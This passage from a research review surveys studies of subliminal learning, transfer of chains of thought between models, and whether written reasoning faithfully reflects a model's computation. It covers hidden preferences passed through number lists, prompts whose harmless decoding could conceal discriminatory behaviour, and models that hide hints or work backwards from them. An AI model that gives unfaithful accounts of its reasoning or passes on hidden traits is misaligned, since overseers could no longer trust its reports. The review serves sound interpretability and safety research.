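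where γ sets how strongly the vectors must stay near the vectors of that text. With γ = 0.01, the decoded words overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% or more on four of the tasks and 86% on the fifth. Accuracy fell by roughly 2% or less, compared with prompts that were free to decode to anything. One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy while decoding, word for word, to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt and decoded to a line of computer code.

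When Khashabi and colleagues steered the prompts towards decoding to true descriptions of the tasks, accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, the same as when they steered them towards irrelevant text.

They give two reasons. First, each word is the nearest word to infinitely many vectors, so a prompt can change without reading any differently. Second, the prompt enters before the first layer, and a deep network can turn small differences there into large differences in output. This fits their finding that the loss shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. They warn that a company could show its customers a harmless decoding of a prompt that discriminates against some job applicants.

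We therefore cannot identify a continuous prompt's strategy by finding the words nearest to it. This result does not apply directly to prompts like those GEPA produces, because the model receives those prompts as words, and each word has exactly one vector. Khashabi and colleagues did not test whether continuous prompts transfer between models. In general, text can be typed into any model, but a continuous prompt fits only models whose input vectors have the same length, and even then the same vector may have a different meaning.

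### Numbers that pass on a preference

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. After training, the student tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student were different models.

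In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two student models on the same million lists, written by a Qwen2.5-7B model that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student built on Llama-3.1-8B did so in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but a smaller version of the experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap.

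The theoretical explanation of Cloud and colleagues relies on the shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts the core of it in a few lines. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model and θ₀ + εv those of the teacher, where v is the direction in which the teacher has moved and ε is the distance. If one training step moves the student by s, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

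‖s‖² − 2ε(s · v).

For a small step this is negative whenever s · v is positive, so the student moves towards the teacher.

To see why s · v should be positive, suppose the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on the number lists. Near θ₀, a small change in the weights changes these outputs by approximately J times that change, for some matrix J. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by εJv. A gradient step of size η on the squared difference is s = ηεJᵀJv, which gives

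s · v = ηε‖Jv‖².

This cannot be negative, and it is positive if the teacher's change affects the number lists at all, even if the lists have nothing to do with cats. But the argument holds only if both models have the same J. A student with different weights has a different J, so training might not move it in the teacher's direction. Even if it did, that might not make the student love cats.

The proof covers one small training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs, which had no assigned meaning. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average,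 compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed only that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the preference in the activations. They found that telling the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one particular vector to its residual stream, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Adding such a vector also changes which numbers a model writes, in ways specific to that model. Adding the matching vector made Qwen and OLMo each better at predicting their own biased number lists, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's.

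Different models are not completely immune. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from many versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured the rise in those runs:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
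|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The theory covers only the top row, where both models are identical just before the teacher acquires its preference. Sharing only the initial random weights also helped. At least one pair that shared neither starting point still showed a rise of 61.1 points, so a common start makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary.

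When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that were the same model as the teacher. However, those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so they carry more meaning than a list of numbers. In a related test, transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left the names out.

Some of the disagreement about the effect comes from training settings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a small add-on to the weights (LoRA), not when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues also saw almost no effect when they trained all the weights on 25,800 lists, but they saw a strong one with 500,000. Another finding by Nief and colleagues is harder to dismiss. A Qwen student said "wolf" in 50% of its answers, but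 in only 13% when they removed the standard opening message used in its training. An untrained model said it in 9%.

Models can pass on skills in the same way as a preference for cats. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a Qwen teacher had learned to count letters with 93% accuracy, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. Students were trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 everyday requests, none of them about counting. They became better at counting letters than students trained on the ordinary model's answers, which someone reading the teacher's answers would have had no reason to expect.

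### What a readable prompt says about a model

Whether a tuned prompt is readable depends largely on the search method. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them. The search for evil twins swaps tokens and produces gibberish, even though the original prompt is readable and has zero divergence. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural wording, the twins became more fluent but matched the original less well. Restricting the search to common English tokens did not significantly change how well they matched. The readability of a tuned prompt is therefore weak evidence about whether a model reasons as people do.

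If a readable prompt reliably raises a model's score, that shows the text helps this model on this task, but not that it helps because of what it means. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models did about as well when irrelevant text replaced a prompt's instructions, or when random labels replaced the correct ones in its worked examples.

Rewording a prompt is one way to test whether its advice matters. If it does, a paraphrase should help about as much as the original, and different advice of the same length should not. It would also help to check whether the model follows the advice. For example, the evolved Lean prompt recommends testing small numbers. If DeepSeek-V3.2 does this no more often with the prompt than without it, the higher score must have another cause.

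## Does one model's chain of thought work for another?

One model's chain of thought often works for another model. A model given another model's reasoning tends to shift towards the answer that reasoning supports, even if that answer is wrong. When the reasoning is complete and correct, a weak model can do almost as well as the stronger model that wrote it. Unfinished reasoning helps less reliably, and it may hardly help at all on problems that are far too hard for the receiving model.

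Reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate section before the final answer, which makes it simple to test whether one model's reasoning works for another. A researcher gives a problem to one model (the writer), copies its chain of thought, and pastes it into the reasoning section of a second model (the reader) that was given the same problem. The reader then continues as if it had written the text itself.

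A chain of thought concerns a single problem, whereas a tuned prompt has to work for a whole task. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) turned chains of thought into general advice. A model gained 3.5 points on average from advice based on its own reasoning and 1.3 points from advice based on another model's.

### Five models and the same text

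In *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) ran the experiment with five open models: Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (1.5 billion parameters), OpenThinker-7B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. They used 100 problems from each of two tests. In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads notes about a patient and calculates a clinical value. In Instruction Induction, it is given five input-output pairs and states the rule that connects them.

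Each model answered under four conditions:

1. Its thinking space was empty.
2. It used its own reasoning.
3. It used another model's reasoning.
4. It used a text that several models had written together, sentence by sentence.

A chain of thought that states the answer would make the test trivial, so Pal and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, delete every sentence that gave a final answer and leave the rest unchanged.

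They then measured consistency, which is how often two models give the same answer when given the same text, averaged over all pairs of models. On MedCalc-Bench, consistency rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%. On Instruction Induction, it rose from 54% to 62%, but the answers there are sentences, so the score measures how similar their meanings are.

The rise on MedCalc-Bench is large. When a model wrote its own reasoning, its answers to the same problem matched each other only about 20 to 50% of the time, so two different models given the same text could agree more often than one model agreed with itself.

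Some of this agreement may still come from text that nearly states the answer. The filter keeps intermediate results, so the model reading the text may sometimes have only the last bit of arithmetic left to do. Copying clearly mattered for the smallest model, Nemotron, which scored 39% on MedCalc-Bench with GPT-OSS's full text and 26% once the stated answers were removed. The other four models' scores changed by five points or less, and two of them went up.

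### Agreement without accuracy

A shared text can make models agree without making them right. These are the scores on MedCalc-Bench with stated answers removed:

| Reader | No text | Own text | GPT-OSS's text | Nemotron's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10% | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 24% | 44% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 43% | 43% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 38% | 40% | 30% |
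| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 41% | 44% | 34% |

GPT-OSS's chain of thought nearly doubled OpenThinker's score. But Nemotron's chain of thought lowered GPT-OSS's score to 24%, from 45% with an empty thinking space, so a strong model does not reliably disregard bad reasoning.

The share of comparisons in which both readers are right cannot exceed the readers' average accuracy. That average was never above about 42% with the texts that these five models wrote, alone or jointly. So if pairs of readers agree 66% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer in at least about 24% of all comparisons.

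The jointly written text was meant to remove the quirks of any one model. Two generator models each propose three continuations of at most 15 tokens. A third model, the evaluator, scores how probable each one is, and the program adds the most probable to the text. This cycle repeats until a generator ends the reasoning or the text reaches its maximum length. On MedCalc-Bench, consistency was highest when GPT-OSS was the evaluator. With QwQ and DAPO as its generators, the readers' average accuracy was 40%, against 39% with GPT-OSS's text alone. The joint text therefore increased agreement but barely improved accuracy, perhaps because a sentence that several models rate as likely may express a mistake that they share.

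Reinforcement learning can also raise consistency without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with rewards for correct answers, then gave their reasoning to the same five readers:

| Writer | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |

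Llama's text improved in every respect. DeepSeek's text led the readers to the same answer more than three times as often as before, but their answers were not correct any more often.

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning texts for medical problems. The texts came from GPT-OSS, DAPO and two of the joint methods. The researchers gave higher ratings to texts that produced more consistency, and their ratings seemed more strongly related to consistency than to accuracy. However, this comparison covers only four sources of text, and the participants judged the reasoning's clarity without having to use it. They rated GPT-OSS's text lowest for clarity, although it improved the accuracy of the models that read it as much as DAPO's did. GPT-OSS was running at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have made its text hard for people to follow.

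In a later summary, *Model Lakes for Cross-Model Understanding*, Pal (2026) proposes this kind of agreement as a fourth way to judge an explanation. The other three are whether a model explains similar cases similarly, whether people find the explanation plausible, and whether it is faithful to what the model computed. The new measure is easy to apply because it needs no human raters or access to activations. But it gives a high score to any text that leads every model to the same wrong answer, so it makes sense only alongside a check that the answers are correct.

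### Copying, scaffolding and the reader's own ability

A model that reads another model's reasoning can get the right answer in several ways, and testing it with the complete text doesn't show which one it used. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, therefore cut each text into ten pieces and gave the reading model progressively more of them. The model had to answer immediately in one version of the test and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

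They used three writers (two versions of Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B) and four weaker readers. The problems came from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers; MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; and ZebraLogic, puzzles in which clues determine how to fill in a table.

With the complete text, the readers scored almost as well as the writers, with average gaps of 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. On their own, the readers had solved 16 to 46% of the AIME problems, compared with 70 to 84% for the writers.

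The partial texts show where the help came from. Cheng and colleagues recorded when a reader first got a problem right and whether the text had stated the full answer by then. This is the share of cases in which the reader was right before the answer appeared:

| | Reader must answer at once | Reader may continue |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | – |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

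On AIME, models that had to answer immediately after reading another model's chain of thought mostly seem to have copied the answer from it. Their scores also rose almost in step, regardless of how good each was at mathematics, as one would expect if they could answer correctly only once the answer appeared in the text.

MMLU-Pro is different because the readers can often answer correctly without the text. Their scores differed before they saw any of the text, and the higher-scoring ones stayed ahead through much of it. Cheng and colleagues give no figure for free continuation on MMLU-Pro because they could not separate the effect of the text from what the readers could answer without it.

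In ZebraLogic, a text can reveal the table one cell at a time. Readers who had to answer immediately first succeeded when the text had revealed 82.8% of the cells on average, while those who could continue needed only 37.7% and worked out the rest.

The 88.1% for AIME includes some problems that the reader could have solved alone. Cheng and colleagues found 494 texts where the reader failed the problem without the text but solved it when given a part that stopped before the answer. In 235 of them, the main help was an approach, such as a useful representation or a way to split the problem into cases. In 234, it was concrete progress, such as a derived equation. The remaining 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked, so the even split is approximate.

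One approach was for a game in which players remove one or four tokens at a time. The text defined a losing position and explained how to find the others from it, but left the calculation to the reader. This comes close to passing on a reasoning strategy. Another text, by contrast, gave the equation 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000, which mainly saved the reader some algebra.

Cheng and colleagues also tried using agreement among the readers to decide when the writer could stop, but early agreement was a poor sign that the readers were right. On AIME, with four readers who had to answer immediately, stopping at the first unanimous answer scored 11.93 points below the writer. Waiting until the readers had agreed on the same answer for two steps in a row scored 1.51 points above the writer, but used 82% of the text. A third of the first agreements came before the text had stated the correct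 answer, compared with a twelfth of the agreements that lasted.

### Finishing another model's work

If each model family has its own way of reasoning, a model should be better at continuing solutions started by a model from its own family than by one from another family. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,000 mathematics problems. Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B started the solutions, and a smaller model from each family finished them. The researchers cut the solutions at 25, 50 and 75% of their total log-probability, which gives more weight to stretches where the next token was hard to predict.

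| Started by | Finished by | Finisher alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-4B | LLaMA-8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| LLaMA-70B | Gemma-1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA-70B | LLaMA-8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Lu and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that model family plays a decisive role. LLaMA-8B finished Gemma's solutions better than Gemma-1B did at every cut because it is better at math. At the first two cuts, LLaMA-8B did worse when finishing solutions from its own family than when working alone.

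A fairer test is whether LLaMA-8B's lead over Gemma-1B shrinks when the text comes from Gemma. Its lead was 1.8 points on Gemma's text and 6.0 on LLaMA's at the first cut, and 3.4 and 7.8 at the second. At the third, the leads were about the same (8.5 and 8.1). There may be a family effect of about four points early in a solution, but which model started the solution and which finished it mattered more.

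Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-1.7B partial reasoning from several models. It did no better with reasoning from Qwen3-235B, which is in the same family and is one of the models whose outputs it had learned from, than with reasoning from the others.

Their study also gives the least encouraging results on partial reasoning. They gave each reader between 20 and 80% of a stronger model's reasoning on mathematics problems that the reader had solved at most once in eight tries. On problems too hard for all ten readers, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. When each reader had its own set of hard problems, the average success rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the partial texts already contained the correct answer. Readers sometimes rejected a correct answer in the partial text and followed a different line of reasoning.

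This conflicts less with the findings of Cheng and colleagues than it may seem to. Their near-perfect transfer used complete texts, which usually state the answer, and their 494 helpful texts include only those that worked. Li and Goyal chose problems on which the reader was weakest. Unfinished reasoning seems to help most when the reader could nearly have solved the problem alone.

Training can make a model's text more useful to other models. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models take turns writing one chain of thought. They trained a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to contribute passages that helped a frozen copy of itself reach the right answer, then paired it with larger models from other companies on 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points for Kimi K2.6 and by 5.2 or 17.7 points for Nemotron 3 Ultra, depending on its thinking mode. Some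 of the gain may come from the procedure, which made the paired models stop and answer, while a model working alone had to reach an answer unprompted.

In a smaller test with Qwen models, the stronger model's mathematics score fell from 96.9% to 93.0% with an untrained partner, but only to 96.1% with a trained one. So the smaller models learned to write something at least partly useful to models that weren't involved in their training.

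### Useful text and the writer's own method

A successful transfer proves that the text contains something a second model can use, but not that the first model solved the problem the way the text describes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 would easily pass a transfer test, even though Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying step in the model's activations. Cheng and colleagues also warn against treating transfer as evidence of faithfulness.

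A model can also solve a problem but write reasoning that is of little use to other models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models growing portions of the reasoning written by 12 models, using only problems that all 12 had solved. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 overall, but its reasoning ranked second to last in how much it helped the small models. It may have skipped steps that a small model needs, or done part of the work without writing it down.

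Better models tended to write less helpful text, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the more accurate writers, ranked first for helpfulness. The ranking of writers was nearly the same for both of the small models that read the texts (a correlation of 0.90), so a text's usefulness depended much more on the text itself than on which of the two read it.

A model's written reasoning can still reveal something about that particular model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge predicted models' answers with the help of written reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit thus came from information about the task that helped predict any of the models' answers. The remaining quarter was specific to Llama,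 but it could reflect which answer Llama would give more than how it reached that answer.

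## Does a model's written reasoning describe what it computes?

A model's written reasoning often describes part of what it computes. It can also leave out the factors that determined the answer, or describe steps the model never carried out, and a reader usually can't detect either problem from the text alone.

Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying, but Lindsey and colleagues traced two paths in the model, one for the size of the answer and one for its last digit. They found the paths by drawing an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature and each line shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another on a particular prompt. To work out what the features meant, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. On these plots, a feature that responds to last digits makes a regular grid, and one that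 responds to the size of the sum makes a diagonal band.

Anthropic's researchers then tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact but the last digit changed, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain. They also found that the same features led to the 95 in the conversation where the model explained itself, so it had not used a different method there.

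A chain of thought can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written after the answer. It is therefore more likely to describe the procedure the model actually used, though it may not.

### Planting a hint

Researchers seldom know the true cause of a model's answer, so they often plant one and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. A typical test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it picks A.
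2. Ask again, with a line such as "the answer is C" added to the prompt.
3. If the model now picks C, the added line probably caused the change. Check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models hints and measured how often the written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that the rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives 1 to 20% for the same study. Averages of 25% and 39% cannot come from rates between 1 and 20%, so the two summaries probably cover different hints or settings.

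Lindsey and colleagues traced how a hint affected a model's computation. They gave the model a trigonometry problem and told it that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but according to the trace, the model had worked backwards and chosen 0.8 because it would produce the hinted answer.

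Newer measurements vary widely. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The training method predicted the rate better than the model's size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but that comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

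These rates depend on the task, the hint, and the program that decides whether a text mentions the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines the effect of that program. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. This could happen if a hint leads the model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. The text would then omit the hint but still describe reasoning the model actually did.

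A planted hint is also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one thing is larger than another and when the question is reversed, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

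### Does the answer depend on the text?

A chain of thought could be complete and correct but have no effect on the answer. To test whether it affects the answer, researchers change the text and let the model continue from the changed version. *Lie to Me* describes three such changes from early work on Claude models: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake and paraphrasing it.

Suppose a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 13 and the perimeter is 30. If it still answers 30 when researchers cut the text before the third side appears, it didn't need the rest of the text. If they change 13 to 16 and it answers 33, the answer depends on that step. If it still answers 30 after that change, the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have corrected the mistake without writing that down. Barez and colleagues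 describe a silent correction like this, where a model gives the third side as 16 but then uses 13 in the sum.

In the early experiments, models often reached the right answer even when their chain of thought was shortened or altered. However, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which corrupting a step affected the answer until 70 to 85% of the way through the chain. This suggests that much of the text influenced the answer, and that the answer was in effect fixed before the last part was written.

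Activations can also reveal what a model will do before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and that probes applied after the reasoning did better. This suggests that the text adds little to what the activations already contain about whether the model will use the hint. It doesn't prove that the model had chosen its answer before it began reasoning, because a probe might only detect that the hint is persuasive.

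All the tests that alter text are open to the objection, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), that they measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. A model may need its written steps but not use them the way a reader would expect.

### Reasoning that belongs to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the meaning of the steps matters at all. English reasoning is too ambiguous for a program to check line by line, so they trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training data included the working of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n that it could explore next, A* calculates

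f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) estimates the number still to go. It always explores the cell with the smallest total. Its working is a list of the cells it adds or finishes with, together with these costs, so a program can verify every line.

The researchers trained some models on mazes with the correct working and solution. Others got the correct solution, but with the working from a different maze. One model saw only solutions. The models learned from 500,000 mazes of one type, and the researchers then tested them on several types:

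| Trained on | Tested on | Solutions only | Correct working | Swapped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | The same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Mazes without loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | The same type | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

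Models trained on reasoning steps swapped between mazes never wrote valid steps for the maze they were given, but they solved about as many mazes as the other models, and sometimes far more. Writing text before the answer helped a great deal, even when the text was unrelated to the problem.

After further training with rewards for correct solutions, correct answers came with valid working less often. One model that had learned from correct working went from solving 56.2% of its mazes to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The length of the working was also a poor guide to difficulty. It correlated closely with the length of A*'s own working on familiar mazes, but not at all on an unfamiliar type.

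Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that intermediate text helps because it is consistent, not because of its meaning. Their results show that text can help without describing a solution, but they are weaker evidence that models ignore the meaning of text when it is relevant. In the table's first row, the model trained on correct working produced valid working for 97.7% of its correct solutions. The content of swapped working is useless as a guide to the path, so a model trained on it has to find the path some other way, possibly by using the extra positions for computation that the visible tokens don't reflect.

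This could even explain why swapped working sometimes gave better results. A mistake in the working will make a model fail unless the model has learned to ignore its working. One test would be to alter the working halfway through a maze, both for models that rely on it and for models that ignore it.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models that reason in English. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the same mazes. But the weaker models that Cheng and colleagues tested could use an approach or equation from another model's unfinished reasoning, so the meaning of that text evidently affected their output.

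Some models write reasoning that people cannot follow. According to Roytburg and colleagues, Jose (2025) measured this with an AI judge that looks for meaningless text. Text that the judge flags may still affect a model, since the gibberish prompts of Melamed and colleagues influenced several models in definite ways. The judge can also miss reasoning that people cannot follow, because, as Roytburg and colleagues point out, each line of a text can make sense while the whole skips steps that only a strong model can fill in.

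### Can written reasoning count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- Changing a step should affect the conclusion.
- The conclusion should come from the steps, and not from some other cause that the text is covering for.
- The text should include every cause that mattered.
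- The steps should meet the usual standards of good reasoning.

The last condition fits poorly with the others. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary, but they also accept that a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning would have to include it.

They treat the 36 + 59 case as a failure of the third condition and call such explanations lossy but not false. That seems generous, since the model described a step that the traced paths don't contain.

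Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by the claims they made. In 217 of them, a central method or safety claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's computation. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35. Barez and colleagues still consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, and don't recommend abandoning them.

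*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) goes further, objecting both to calling the text "reasoning" and to assuming that readable or correct steps must be strongly connected to the answer. The maze experiments support the second objection, but they don't show that the steps and the answer are generally unconnected.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes the other side in an August 2025 post titled "CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness". The two positions are partly compatible, because a chain of thought that omits a hint can still contain an equation the model used. A person can check this by changing the equation. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar check for the reasons a model gives. Researchers change the factor that the chain of thought presents as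 decisive, then see whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. Someone trying to state a model's strategy can therefore use its chain of thought as a source of hypotheses to test.

### Reporting a known rule

Instead of looking at what a model happens to write, one can ask it directly for its decision rule. The difficulty is knowing the right answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by training the rule in. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option o with the higher score

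w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅,

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. The researchers used each model's choices in new cases to estimate the weights it had learned. These estimates matched the intended weights well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. Then, in separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

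The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the same models' reports had correlations near zero, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations. Still, a correlation of about 0.5 means the reports accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights.

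Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is less strict, because what the models had already learned about people's preferences probably shaped both their choices and their reports.

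The models may have done this without inspecting anything inside themselves. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on the choices might have taught the models to describe the weights as a side effect. The weights also only summarise behaviour. They predict which flat the model will choose but don't describe how the network combines the attributes, and Claude's account of 36 + 59 was wrong about this kind of internal step.

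*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for odd responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B was asked about code with parameters called "max" and "min", and misstated the range of the result in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

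Such experiments let researchers ask a model whether a particular edit would change its response, then check its answer. Models trained to answer this question improved substantially on new cases, including prompts from a different source and tests with planted hints. Training models to give open-ended explanations instead had mixed results.

### Turning activations into words

Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to give clues to a secret word without writing it, and the oracle named the word, "tree". However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from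 that text, so a correct answer may reveal nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the text alone.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. They train two copies of a model together. One, V, turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the other, R, turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces the average of

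‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The score runs from 0, for a method that always guesses the average vector, to 1 for a perfect copy. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text that the model was reading. To test the descriptions, they paraphrased them or translated them into French. This barely hurt the reconstruction, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as they intended in about half the attempts.

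The method also helped with a case much like 36 + 59. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem.

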